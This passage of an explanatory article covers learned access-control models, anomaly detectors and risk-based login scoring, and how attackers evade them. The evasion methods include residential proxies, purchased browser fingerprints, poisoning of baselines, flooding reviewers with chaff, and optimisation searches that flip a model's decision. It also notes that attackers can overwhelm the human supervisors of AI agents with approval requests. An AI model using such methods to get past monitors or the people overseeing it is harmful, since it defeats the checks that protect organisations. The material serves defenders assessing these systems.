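# Learned access control and anomaly detection when attackers control the signals

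## What learned gatekeepers and anomaly detectors do

Access control determines which people and programs may read, change, copy or delete which files. It comes after authentication, in which someone proves their identity with a password, key or fingerprint. A person who passes authentication can still lack permission to open the payroll. For most of the history of computing, administrators wrote access rules by hand. Organisations now leave some access decisions to machine-learned models, and they use other models, called anomaly detectors, to examine records of what people did with their access.

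Both kinds of model assess a request using *context signals*, which are any facts about the request other than the credential itself, such as the location, the device, the time of day, the account's past behaviour or the reason entered in a form. An attacker who has stolen a credential can often supply many of these facts too.

### Access control by role and by attribute

The simplest arrangement is the access control list, in which each file carries a list of the identities that may use it. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), written for US federal agencies, describes its weakness. If nobody remembers to take people off the lists, users accumulate privileges over the years.

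In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to a role, such as manager or analyst, and then assigns people to roles. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992, and according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it has since become the predominant model. Roles work well when the right to open a file follows from a person's job, but badly when it depends on several things at once. Hu and colleagues give the example of medical records, where access may depend on the reader's location and whether they have had recent privacy training. With roles alone, an administrator needs a separate role for every combination, so ten jobs, five sites and two states of training require a hundred roles, a problem known as "role explosion".

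Attribute-based access control applies rules to attributes of the person (job, department, clearance) and of the file (owner, type, classification), instead of requiring all access to go through roles. For each request, the system evaluates the rules using these attributes and what Hu and colleagues call environment conditions, such as the time, the location or the current threat level, then enforces the result. In their example, a rule lets every nurse practitioner in cardiology view the records of heart patients. If one of those nurses moves to another department, updating that one attribute removes the access without a change to the rule. An access list is a special case that uses only the person's identity, and role-based access control is a special case that uses only the person's role.

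The survey *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explains that skilled people have to design the attributes, assign them to every user and resource, and write the rules. They make mistakes. Some users keep access they should have lost, because being generous with access saves the administrator work, and others lack access they need.

### Models that replace the written policy

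Machine learning was first used to help these administrators. In policy mining, an algorithm uses old logs or access lists to generate candidate rules that would reproduce them, and a human can then read and correct the rules. A more radical approach omits the rules and uses a *learned gatekeeper*, a machine-learned model whose output itself determines whether a request is granted, denied or questioned.

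The usual reference point for this idea is the system proposed in *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control* (Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022). Earlier systems had used simpler machine learning for access decisions, but this one trained a deep neural network on past grants and denials. Each training example in the paper's synthetic data contains a user, a resource, eight to thirteen facts about each, and four binary digits that show which of four operations the user may perform. The facts are raw records that an organisation already holds, such as a joining date or a log of past accesses, so nobody has to engineer attributes from them. For a new request, the system looks up the facts, encodes them as numbers and feeds them to the network, which returns a probability for each operation. The system then grants or denies each operation by comparing its probability with a threshold of 0.5.

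Nobi and colleagues tested three network designs on two sets of Amazon access records and on records from eight synthetic organisations, training on 80% of each set and testing on the rest. On most of the balanced sets, the networks granted fewer than 5% of the requests that deserved refusal and more than 95% of those that deserved a grant. Two rule-mining algorithms hardly ever granted wrongly, but one granted only 20% to 85% of legitimate requests and the other never more than 25%. The networks did worse on the real data. In the larger Amazon set, about 93% of the recorded decisions were grants, and the networks also favoured granting, with a high share of wrong grants. The evidence for a clear advantage over older methods therefore comes from the synthetic organisations, which a program generated from rules, although the researchers hid some of the facts from the models to make the data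 more like those of real organisations.

Without a written policy, decisions are also harder to explain and permissions are harder to change. An administrator can point to the rule behind a decision, but a network needs a separate technique to estimate which facts mattered. Nobi and colleagues tried two such techniques, and both gave only approximate explanations. To change the policy, somebody has to retrain the network or adjust it with new examples instead of editing a rule, and the adjustment can introduce errors in permissions the network previously got right. The researchers suggested running the network alongside role or attribute rules, perhaps only as a monitor, rather than replacing those rules immediately.

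Language models have since been used as gatekeepers too. Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, fine-tuned a small one, Mistral 7B, to answer requests with "allow" or "deny" and a written explanation, and reported 98.5% accuracy, against 58.5% for an attribute-based comparison system. The training data were 10,000 synthetic records from a homework submission and grading system, and a program determined the correct answer for each from seven written policies. The result shows that a language model can imitate rules that ordinary code already applies exactly, but it is weaker evidence about decisions for which nobody has written a rule. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) comes closer to testing such decisions. It collected 307 short statements of privacy preferences from phone users and compared models' decisions about app permissions with people's own, 14,682 decisions in all.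 It also discusses passing uncertain cases back to the user.

Most office workers meet a more limited kind of gatekeeper. Microsoft's *Risk-based access policies* describes how its identity service analyses hundreds of signals during each sign-in and computes a risk level, which represents the probability that the request is not authorised. Microsoft says the service relies on machine learning. A written policy set by the customer then determines, from the risk level, whether the service allows the sign-in, blocks it, or demands further proof of identity. Demanding further proof allows the service to handle uncertain cases without locking anyone out.

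Researchers have proposed a tighter combination, in which mined rules decide the requests they cover and a learned model decides those that no rule covers or on which the rules conflict. A small fixed program, called the shield, sits between the model and the files and blocks anything on a hand-written deny list, whatever the model decides. Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, checked such deny lists against five public policies and found that they can be wrong too. Between 50% and 70% of the entries that faithfully copied an explicit restriction from the policy text blocked something that the policy as a whole allows. This was nearly always because a sentence of the form "only X may do this" applied only within its own section, while a rule elsewhere granted the same thing to somebody else. Deployed unchecked, the lists would have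 blocked between 16% and 78% of everything the policies grant.

### Anomaly detection

A gatekeeper decides whether to allow an action before it happens. An anomaly detector usually works on events that have already happened or are under way, and it outputs an alert for a human to read. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes anomaly detection as treating whatever is unusual for a given user or computer as suspect. An older method, signature detection, looks for patterns that somebody has specified in advance as bad. It catches known attacks promptly but misses new ones. Because anomaly detection needs no description of the attack, it can catch a new attack or an employee misusing legitimate access.

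What it needs is a *baseline*, a learned record of what is normal for a person, device or service, and a threshold that fixes how far an event may stray before the system raises an alert. A toy version takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose an engineer opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the daily ups and downs) of 12. The detector scores each day as

score = (files opened − 40) / 12

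and raises an alert when the score passes 3, which happens above 76 files. A day on which the account opens 400 files scores 30. Working detectors combine many such measurements and use richer models of normality, but they keep the two parts, and the threshold always involves the same exchange. If the security team lowers it to 2, the detector catches quieter thefts and also flags more busy afternoons.

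One thing organisations hope to catch this way is *exfiltration*, the unauthorised removal of data. It may show up as an unusual volume of outgoing traffic, a destination the account has never used, or someone suddenly opening files unrelated to their work. These signs don't prove theft, since the engineer who opens 400 files may be moving a project to a new server. The detector can also miss a theft if a colleague copies only 70 files, all of them secret, and stays under the threshold.

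Anomaly detectors and gatekeepers overlap. Microsoft explains its sign-in policy by saying that most users have a normal behaviour and that it may be risky to let them straight in when they depart from it. The policy uses anomaly detection to control access, so a mistaken refusal stops a colleague from working, whereas a mistaken alert would only take a few minutes of an analyst's time.

### Counting the errors

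A hypothetical organisation of 2,000 people guards a store of valuable files, such as an AI company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The organisation's systems record 1,000,000 access events a day, about 500 per person, including automatic activity. On a bad day, 20 of those events are hostile. The security team can read 50 alerts a day. On a day without an attack, every alert is false, so 50 is also the team's *alert budget*, the number of false alarms it can read in a day.

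The proportions follow Axelsson, who imagined a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in about ten records. One security officer, who also had other duties, watched the system. Axelsson had to assume the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get. The 20 hostile events are also an assumption, so a team applying the example to its own network should use its own number.

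Suppose that on the bad day the detector raises exactly as many alerts as the team can read, and that the day turns out like this:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hostile events | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless events | 35 | 999,945 | 999,980 |
| Total | 50 | 999,950 | 1,000,000 |

Four measures describe the result.

- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that the system flags or blocks: 35 out of 999,980, or 0.0035%.
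- The *false negative rate* is the share of hostile events that it lets through: 5 out of 20, or 25%.
- *Recall* is the share of hostile events that it catches, which is one minus the false negative rate: 75%.
- *Precision* is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 15 out of 50, or 30%.

The false positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that trigger alerts, while precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so a detector can have a tiny false positive rate even when most of its alerts are wrong. This is true of the detector in this example, even with generous counts. Working out how low the rate must be for alerts to be worth reading takes a separate calculation. Plain accuracy, the share of all events that a system gets right, is nearly useless here because a detector that never raised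 an alert would be right about 99.998% of the day's events.

The same measures apply to a gatekeeper, with "refused" in place of "alert", but the literature on access control often swaps "positive" and "negative". Nobi and colleagues call a grant a "positive", so their false positive is a wrongful grant, which a security team would call a false negative. In the security team's terms, the study's false negative and false positive rates were both under 5% on most of the balanced sets. At a false positive rate of 5%, the organisation's gatekeeper would refuse about 50,000 legitimate requests in a working day.

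### Three ways in

All these rates apply to a system that nobody is trying to fool. An attacker can change the model's inputs when it makes a decision, change what it learns, or wear out the people who read its alerts.

*Evasion* means changing a model's inputs at decision time. NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, places it at the deployment stage, after training, when the attacker can alter only the inputs. An attacker evades a gatekeeper by making a stolen account's session resemble its owner's, and evades the toy detector above by staying below 76 files a day. Some forms need no knowledge of the model's workings, because the attacker can submit requests, observe the answers and adjust. An attacker who knows the defence and keeps adjusting in this way is called an *adaptive attacker*. Nobi and colleagues recognised the danger to their own network, and noted that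 an attacker cannot alter every fact about a user with equal ease.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, while the model learns. The attacker inserts or modifies training data so that the model later gives wrong answers. Attackers have few chances to do this to an access model trained once on old records, but they can try every day against a detector that keeps updating its baseline, because today's behaviour becomes part of what counts as normal tomorrow. Axelsson listed among the drawbacks of anomaly detection that an attacker might teach the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Poisoning can also cause the opposite error, in which the system treats legitimate activity as suspect. NIST lists an availability breakdown, in which legitimate users can no longer get reliable service, as one possible aim of poisoning.

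The third route targets the people who review alerts rather than the model. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, describes adversaries who flood a system with junk data to multiply detections and waste analysts' time. It adds that an attacker can overwhelm the human supervisors of AI agents with trivial actions that need approval. In the organisation of 2,000, a few hundred provoked alerts would be enough for analysts to miss the real theft even if the detector flagged it correctly. Analysts may also pay little attention to the alerts they do open, because people who have seen many false alarms stop expecting a real one. This is known as *alert fatigue*. Axelsson traces to a 1948 work on ordinary electronic alarms the point that an intruder does better to try during normal operation, when the staff are used to false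 alarms.

How far an attacker gets with evasion or poisoning depends largely on who controls the signals. A *writable signal* is one that the attacker can set, imitate or influence, such as a stated reason. An *attested signal* comes with proof that the attacker cannot forge without breaking hardware or cryptography. Sarghaleh and Hazrati build their security model on this difference. They assume an attacker who may control the learned model completely, including its training data, and who may manipulate any attribute that lacks attestation. The fixed shield is then the only remaining protection for the files, and it blocks only requests that its deny list covers and that can be identified from attributes the attacker could not alter.

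## Listing the signals and who can change them

Anyone assessing a learned access control system or an anomaly detector first needs a list of its context signals. For each signal, they need to know who controls it, how hard it would be for an attacker to change, and what evidence supports it. The list can be long. *Zero Trust Score-based Network-level Access Control in Enterprise Networks* (Bradatsch, Miroshkin and colleagues, 2024) describes 29 attributes that a company network could use to decide how far to trust a request.

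### An inventory of signals

The table groups common signals by where they come from, starting with those that an attacker can change most cheaply.

| Group | Signal | Who writes it | What an attacker needs | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared | Browser string (the name and version a browser reports) | The requester's software | A changed setting | Nothing |
| Self-declared | Stated reason | The requester | A plausible sentence | Nothing, unless somebody checks it |
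| Borrowed | Network location | The internet provider | A rented connection in the right place | The connection is real, but anyone may be using it |
| Borrowed | Browser fingerprint (fonts, screen size, graphics and similar details) | The owner's device | A copy taken by malware or a phishing page | A match with earlier visits |
| Borrowed | Logged-in session | The service, which stores a cookie in the browser | The stolen cookie | The service issued the cookie, but cannot tell who is presenting it |
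| Accumulated | Login frequency, usual hours | The service's logs | Knowledge of the owner's habits, or time to build up new ones | The logs |
| Administrator-owned | Job role | An administrator or the personnel department | An administrator's account, or the account of someone who has the role | The staff directory |
| Attested | Device key | A chip or protected store in the device | The device itself, or a way to break its protection | A signature that only the key can produce |

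The group a signal belongs to depends on where the service reads it. If a service takes the network address from the connection itself, an attacker has to control a machine at that address to receive the reply. Some services instead read the address from a line in the request where an intermediate server is supposed to record the original sender. The attacker can write that line, so the address is self-declared. Patch level is also self-declared if the laptop reports it and no management system checks the report.

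An attacker can rarely change the job roles recorded in the staff directory, but someone who steals a finance manager's account gets the manager's role along with it. Job role is therefore good evidence of what an account is allowed to do, but it doesn't help identify who is using it.

In *Attribute Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for ABAC and TBAC Systems* (2024), Bradatsch, Hermann and Kargl rated fifteen signals by how easily six types of attacker, from a "basic user" with few skills to a nation state, could forge them. The researchers asked three professional penetration testers how hard each signal was to fake, and interviewed security experts and IT managers about how well organisations protect each one.

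For a model of a large company, a few experts rated patch level, device type and connection security as at high risk from every attacker, because even an unskilled one can run current software. They judged that usual access time would resist only the two least skilled types of attacker, since the others could find the right hours by trying. Pairing a person with their usual device would fail only against insiders and nation states. The device certificate, which relies on a key in protected storage, was rated at low risk from everyone except a nation state. Because nobody measured any break-ins, these ratings are more useful for ranking signals than for estimating the chance of an attack.

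The ranking is directly useful in systems that add up points for each signal. Bradatsch and colleagues recommend giving the most weight to the signals that are hardest to forge. They describe a billing system that gives too many points for usual hours and up-to-date software, so an attacker who matches both could reach the threshold without the device certificate or even the right password.

### How risk-based authentication scores a login

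Microsoft's sign-in policy uses risk-based authentication, in which a service scores each login and asks for further proof of identity when the score is high. Companies rarely publish how they compute the score. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published a way to compute one and tested it on LinkedIn's records. Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, report that Google, Amazon and LinkedIn have used a model of this type and probably still do in some form.

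The method multiplies one factor for each signal and a final factor for the account. With two signals, country and browser, the simplest version is

score = [p(country) / p(country | user)] × [p(browser) / p(browser | user)] × [p(user | attack) / p(user | legitimate)]

Here p(country) is the share of all logins to the service that come from that country, and p(country | user) is the share of this user's past logins that do. The browser factor works the same way. In the final factor, p(user | attack) is the chance that an attack targets this user, and p(user | legitimate) is this user's share of all legitimate logins.

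A value common among everyone raises the score because of how Freeman and colleagues derive the formula. They start from an ideal test, which divides the probability of seeing these signals in an attack on the account by the probability of seeing them when the owner logs in. Services have too few recorded attacks to estimate the first probability directly, so the researchers assume that the signals are independent of each other and that an attacker's signals do not depend on whose account is under attack. Bayes' theorem then lets them replace the first probability with two quantities a service can estimate: how common the value is overall, and how often it belongs to an attacker. A reputation list of suspicious addresses can supply the second quantity. Wiefling and colleagues leave that quantity out of most of their tests, which gives the shorter formula above.

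The assumption that an attacker's signals don't depend on the victim is reasonable for somebody trying a million stolen passwords from one rented server. It fails when the attacker finds out where the victim lives and rents an IP address there.

Suppose an attacker has a user's password and the account factor is 1. The attacker's country accounts for 1% of all logins but only 0.1% of this user's, and the attacker's browser accounts for 5% of all logins but only 0.5% of this user's. The score is (0.01/0.001) × (0.05/0.005) = 100. The user's own country accounts for 2% of all logins and 90% of the user's, so an attacker with an address there lowers the score to (0.02/0.9) × 10, or about 0.22. If the attacker also copies the user's browser, which accounts for 5% of all logins and 80% of the user's, the score falls to (0.02/0.9) × (0.05/0.8), or about 0.0014.

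The owner's own logins produce some of the same numbers:

| Login | Country factor | Browser factor | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attacker abroad, unfamiliar browser | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Owner travelling in that country with the usual laptop | 10 | 0.063 | 0.63 |
| Attacker with an address in the owner's country | 0.022 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Owner at home with a new laptop | 0.022 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Attacker with the right country and browser | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.0014 |
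| Owner at home with the usual laptop | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.0014 |

A threshold of 1 stops only the first attacker. Lowering it to 0.2 also catches the attacker who rents a local address, but the service then questions the owner whenever they switch to a new laptop or travel to that country. No threshold can separate the last two rows, because their inputs are the same. Freeman and colleagues point out that an attacker who can copy every signal gains nothing more from knowing how the formula works.

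Real systems divide location more finely than the example does. Wiefling and colleagues gave the exact network address a weight of 0.6, the network operator 0.3 and the country only 0.1, so matching only the country helps an attacker less.

The account factor also makes some accounts easier to attack than others. Without records of past attacks, Wiefling and colleagues treat every account as an equally likely target. The factor is then the average number of logins per user divided by the user's own number of logins. If the average is 4, an account with 40 logins gets a factor of 0.1 and an account with a single login gets 4. The same suspicious country and browser therefore produce a score 40 times lower on the busy account. An attacker can benefit from this without forging login frequency, by choosing a victim who logs in often.

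### Attackers who borrow an address

LinkedIn's records from the first half of 2015 show that a login from a familiar country can still come from an attacker. Freeman and colleagues compared each login with the countries in the user's history. The country matched for 96.3% of legitimate logins and 1.0% of attempts in an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But it also matched for 93.3% of logins to accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. LinkedIn already checked the country, so these attacks had got past that check, and the 93.3% figure does not describe attackers in general. It also does not show whether the intruders chose local addresses on purpose or happened to live nearby.

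Later reports describe attackers deliberately choosing the location they appear to log in from. *Microsoft: BEC Attackers Evade 'Impossible Travel' Flags With Residential IP Addresses* (Dark Reading, 2023) covers a May 2023 warning from Microsoft about criminals who take over business email accounts to commit fraud. They buy stolen passwords together with the victim's IP address, then rent residential IP addresses that match the victim's location. This defeats "impossible travel" alerts, which fire when one account is active in two places in less time than the journey would take. Microsoft most often saw the tactic from groups in Asia and one Eastern European country.

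The addresses come from residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections so that it appears to come from an ordinary household. *Residential Proxy Networks Are Enabling Account Takeover That Perimeter Controls Cannot See*, published by RH-ISAC, an industry body for retail and hospitality companies, describes their use in bulk attacks. It uses 2024 and 2025 client data from Accertify, a company that sells fraud detection. Accertify saw attackers in six industries move from data-centre addresses to residential ones. Single attacks made up to 12 million login attempts, and 1% to 2% of the stolen passwords worked, which exposed as many as 200,000 accounts.

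Residential proxies also weaken the reputation lists that Freeman's full formula relies on. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attacks, analysed 4 billion malicious sessions aimed at the edge of company networks. It found that controls based on address reputation failed 78% of the time against attacks through residential proxies, because the addresses changed faster than the lists could record them (summarised in Tech Jack Solutions, 2026). The figure covers only address reputation, and a login from a clean address can still be rejected because of its browser, its hour or a missing device key.

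### Attackers who copy a browser

An attacker who also wants to match the victim's browser can buy a copy of its profile. Campobasso and Allodi (2020), in *Impersonation-as-a-Service*, studied an invitation-only Russian market that offered about 262,000 profiles of internet users in 213 countries and territories. Malware on the victims' computers collected their passwords, cookies and browser details. A buyer loaded the profile into a browser extension, which reproduced the victim's browser and could send traffic through a proxy near the victim's home. Profiles cost between $0.70 and $96, and half cost $5 or less.

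The market could also keep the copies up to date. The median time between infection and a profile's last update ranged from ten hours to four days, and some profiles received updates for months. If a victim changed a password or updated the browser, the malware could collect the new details. Buyers could search for profiles by country and by the websites they held passwords for, which was enough to find people at a particular organisation. Access to cryptocurrency and money-transfer accounts raised prices most, so many buyers probably wanted money rather than company files.

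Campobasso and Allodi bought no profiles, for ethical reasons, so they document what was for sale but not how often a purchased profile fooled a login system. Only 4.3% of the profiles contained a fingerprint taken directly from the victim's device. For the rest, the market offered to generate one from the stolen data. The market was still active when *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) measured its sales, so customers evidently found the profiles worth buying.

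An attacker can copy a browser's fingerprint without malware, because any web page can run the scripts that collect it, including a phishing page that asks for the password at the same time. *Rods with Laser Beams* (Sanchez-Rola, Bilge and colleagues, 2023) found that the share of phishing pages using fingerprinting rose steadily during the study and was twice as high in the last month as in the first.

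In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing* (2022), Lin, Ilia and colleagues tested whether a copied browser fingerprint could pass for the original device. Of 300 popular websites, they found 16 that used details of the browser to recognise returning devices, while the others relied on cookies. Using their own accounts, the researchers let a mock phishing page collect the fingerprint of a Mac, then tried to log in with the right password from a Windows laptop that imitated it. Fourteen of the 16 sites normally demanded a second factor, such as a code sent to a phone, when someone used a new device. Nine of them let the Windows laptop in without one.

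The outcome depended mainly on how each site handled the network address:

- Five of the nine sites that failed did not check the address at all.
- Three compared it with earlier addresses, but accepted one that the researchers had written into the request themselves.
- One accepted any address in the victim's city.

The five sites that resisted all required an address that the owner had used before, which the researchers could not fake. An attacker with malware on the owner's computer might still be able to send traffic from that address.

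Lin and colleagues also tried a stolen session on a web infrastructure company's site. At first the site accepted the stolen cookie only from a known address and a matching browser. When the researchers returned some months later, the company had removed both checks, and the cookie worked from any device at any address. A list of signals can therefore become outdated even if attackers don't change their methods.

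### What risk-based authentication still stops

Most attackers do not go to this trouble. Wiefling and colleagues studied a year of activity on a login service run by the Norwegian telecom company Telenor, with 3.3 million users and 31.3 million login attempts. About 97% of the attacks they identified, about 2.2 million, came from a different country than the victim, and only 58,000 came from the same country. Even a crude location check stops much of this traffic, though an organisation guarding a few very valuable files has more reason to worry about the other 3%.

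The researchers replayed the legitimate logins to see how often the service would have asked honest users for further proof. They compared three simulated attackers, all with the right password. The first used addresses and browsers from around the world, the second an address in Norway and a popular browser, and the third tried to match the typical location and device of the users it targeted. For a user with twelve past logins, the median results were:

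| Attackers stopped | Worldwide addresses | Norwegian address | Typical location and device |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.5% | one check every 4 logins | every 3 | every 2.4 |
| 99% | every 6 | every 4 | every 4 |
| 98% | every 12 | every 6 | every 6 |
| 90% | none | every 12 | every 12 |

The third attacker sounds like the buyer of a stolen profile but is weaker. Wiefling and colleagues built it from Norwegian addresses already linked to attacks and the browsers most common in failed logins, so it rarely had the victim's exact address or browser. Better evidence about determined attackers comes from 87 real takeovers that Telenor's security team had detected. The method would have required further proof in 68 of them (78%) at a setting that asked honest users for it at every sixth login. Covering four more takeovers would have meant asking honest users more often than every second login.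 Covering 78 of the 87 would have meant asking at every login, which is the same as requiring a second factor from everybody.

These results count an attack as stopped once the service asks for further proof, but some attackers can provide it. Campobasso and Allodi note that a stolen profile often includes the victim's email account, where the attacker can read the code the service sends. The 87 cases also exclude any takeover that nobody noticed, and an intruder who copied every signal would be among the hardest to notice.

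The burden on honest users depends on how often they log in. With the system set to stop 99% of the second and third attackers, the average daily user faced a check at every fourth login, while people who logged in weekly or less faced one almost every time. In the organisation of 2,000 people, the rate for daily users would mean about 500 extra checks a day if everyone logged in once a day. Infrequent users face more checks partly because their browser has often updated or their address has changed since their last visit.

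Wiefling and colleagues also tried adding records of past attacks to the score. Counting failed logins against each account helped separate real takeovers from honest logins at most settings, but gave worse results against the three simulated attackers. When they also penalised the addresses and browsers that attackers had used, honest users faced more checks, whichever attacker the system had to stop. Attackers tended to choose popular browsers, so the penalty also fell on the many honest people who used them.

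The service can also make location harder to fake by measuring the round-trip time, which is how long a device takes to answer a message. An attacker can delay the answer, but cannot make a distant device reply sooner than the network allows. Wiefling and colleagues expect this to expose the proxies that the Russian market offered, because the message has to travel on from the proxy to the attacker. Their data are only suggestive, because they had a single measurement per login, all from mobile phones, and the times within a country typically varied by 290 milliseconds. The average times still differed significantly between some countries, and between some regions of Norway. An attacker who operates a device in the right area can pass the test, but that costs more than renting an address.

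Designers can also limit what a weak signal can do. Android's Smart Lock feature treats certain places and nearby devices as trusted. *MRAAC* (Chen, Hengartner and Khan, 2024) explains that in early versions these signals could unlock a locked phone, so a colleague could open it just by being in the owner's office. Since Android 10, the signals can only keep an unlocked phone open for longer. A colleague can still use the phone if the owner unlocks it at work and leaves it on the desk.

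## Testing an access model against altered attributes

An inventory shows which signals an attacker can change, but not whether changing them is enough to open a file. That depends on how heavily the model relies on those signals. Suppose two small access models, A and B, control access to the same files. Each computes a score from three inputs between 0 and 1: whether the person holds the right role (0 or 1), how much expertise they have, and how often they log in. Each model grants access when its score is above 0.

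score A = −3 + 3·role + 1.5·expertise + 1·login frequency

score B = −3 + 2·role + 2·expertise + 1.5·login frequency

An administrator assigns the role. Users can alter the other two signals, because staff rate their own expertise on a profile page and anyone can log in more often.

| Person | Role | Expertise | Login frequency | Score A | Score B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary role holder | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
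| Ordinary colleague without the role | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −1.6 |
| Attacker without the role, other signals at their maximum | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The models make the same decision about each of the first two people, so a test on ordinary past requests could give both the same accuracy, even though only B admits the attacker. Accuracy figures like those reported for the neural-network gatekeepers therefore don't show how a model treats someone who deliberately alters their attributes.

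### Searching for a change that opens the file

Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu (2022), who also worked on the neural-network gatekeeper described earlier, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker starts with a refused request x and looks for a change r that makes the following sum as small as possible:

L(x + r, grant) + λ‖r‖

L is the loss, which shrinks as the model gets closer to granting the altered request. The term ‖r‖ measures the size of the change, and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. Without this penalty, the search could change every attribute at once.

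Some attributes are harder to reach than others, so the researchers also tried a version that gives each attribute a weight v:

L(x + r, grant) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

The symbol ⊙ means that the search multiplies each attribute's change by that attribute's weight before measuring the total. A change to a heavily weighted attribute adds more to the total, so the search tends to change the others instead.

They adapted the formula from LowProFool, a method for attacking loan decisions that Ballet, Renard and colleagues introduced in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019). The method starts with no change and computes the gradient, which is how fast the sum changes with each attribute. It takes a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, brings any value that has left its natural range back within it, and repeats. At the end, it keeps the smallest change that reversed the decision.

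Nobi, Krishnan and Sandhu ran their attack on two simulated access control systems. The models were ResNets, a kind of neural network first developed for recognising images. The attacker had full knowledge of the models and so could compute the gradient.

Because of where the weights came from, a lower attack success rate with them than without them doesn't measure how much protection an organisation gains from guarding some attributes well.

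### What the weights measured

The researchers based each attribute's weight on its correlation with the decision, so an attribute that closely tracked who got access received a high weight whether or not anybody protected it. In Ballet and colleagues' loan example, the weights represented how likely a human expert was to check each fact on an application. Correlation is a rough but sensible proxy for that, since an expert probably does look harder at income than at the number of pets, but it is a poor proxy for how well an attribute is protected.

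If nearly every laptop in the training data has a valid device certificate, whether or not its user got access, the certificate's correlation with the decision is close to zero. The search then treats the certificate as very easy to forge, although the experts in the previous section thought that only a nation state was likely to manage it. Self-rated expertise might correlate strongly with access because experienced staff hold more permissions. The search would then treat it as hard to change, although changing it takes a few seconds.

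The success rate should fall somewhat anyway, since the weights discourage the attack from changing the attributes that best predict the decision. Ballet and colleagues saw this effect in tests on four financial datasets. DeepFool, an attack that ignores the weights, succeeded about 100% of the time, while LowProFool succeeded close to 95% of the time on three datasets and 86% on the fourth. LowProFool's changes were also 1.7 times larger on average, because it had to make up for leaving the important attributes alone.

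A high weight also doesn't prevent the search from changing an attribute. Suppose gatekeeper A scores a colleague who lacks the role but whose expertise and login frequency are already at 1. The score is −0.5, and with a common form of the loss, ln(1 + e^−score), the loss is 0.97. Giving this person the role would raise the score to 2.5 and cut the loss to 0.08. If the penalty for changing the role is 0.5, the sum of loss and penalty falls from 0.97 to 0.58, so the search makes the change, which counts as a success. If the penalty is 2, the sum would rise to 2.08, so the search doesn't change the role. The results differ only because the tester chose a different penalty, since the model and the security of the role are the same in both cases.

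Some of the weighted attack's successes may therefore depend on attributes that a real attacker could never alter. The penalty may also have steered the search away from attributes that were easy to alter, so that it missed attacks that would have worked.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, propose measuring a change by the money or effort it requires from the attacker instead of by its size. Researchers limit the size of changes to images so that people won't notice them, but Kireev and colleagues point out that this makes little sense for tabular data. Nobody can say whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a small change, but it has a price. A change can also require more money or effort in one direction than in the other. For example, an attacker can easily add logins to an account's history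 but cannot easily remove them.

In their version, the attacker first discards any change that is impossible. Among the rest, the attacker looks for one that reverses the decision at a total cost no higher than a fixed budget ε:

F(x′) ≠ F(x), with c(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here F is the model's decision, x′ is the altered request and c is the cost of changing the original request into x′. The budget is a hard limit rather than a penalty. The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, not their exact values. A model that withstands an attacker whose costs equal that bound also withstands any attacker whose costs are higher.

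Suppose that, for gatekeeper B, raising an expertise rating takes no time and raising login frequency by 0.1 takes at least a week. An attacker whose login frequency starts at 0 can reach 0.4 in four weeks. The score is −3 + 2 + 0.6 = −0.4, and B denies access. A colleague whose login frequency is already 0.5 can reach 0.9 in the same time, for a score of +0.35, and gets in. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on the account's starting point as well as on the model.

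### A check with the most favourable values

An assessor who has no cost estimates can still run a simpler test. It needs the signal inventory and the ability to submit requests to the model:

1. Take a request that the model ought to refuse.
2. Leave every attribute that the attacker cannot change as it is.
3. Set each writable signal to the value that helps the attacker most.
4. See whether the model grants the request.

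This is the third row of the opening table. Without the role, a person can score at most −0.5 with gatekeeper A, so changing the other two signals cannot open the file. With gatekeeper B, the same person reaches +0.5. The assessor can repeat the test for every request in the test set that should be refused and report the share that become grants. Unlike a success rate based on correlation weights, that share reflects this particular organisation's writable signals.

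The check shows what an attacker can gain by altering signals from a given starting account, so the assessor should include accounts that an attacker could plausibly steal. Somebody who steals a role holder's account starts with the role already set to 1, and then even A requires very little more.

The check should also cover missing values. Nobi and colleagues warn in their survey that attackers may gain access by hiding attributes as well as by changing them. For example, if a model subtracts points for recent failed logins and treats a blank as zero, an attacker may avoid the penalty by hiding the count.

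For some models, a single run per starting request gives an exact answer. This is true of gatekeepers A and B, because a higher value in any writable signal always raises the score, whatever the other signals are. It is also true of any model in which each signal moves the score in only one direction, any model that adds separate points for each signal, and the risk score in the previous section, which multiplies separate factors for country and browser. There, the attacker does best by making each factor as small as possible, and the choice of country doesn't affect which browser is best.

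The single run can fail when the best value of one signal depends on another. Suppose a company's branch staff work in the evening and its head-office staff work during the day. A model trained on their records might learn this rule, in which each signal is 0 or 1:

score = −0.5 + evening + head office − 2·(evening × head office)

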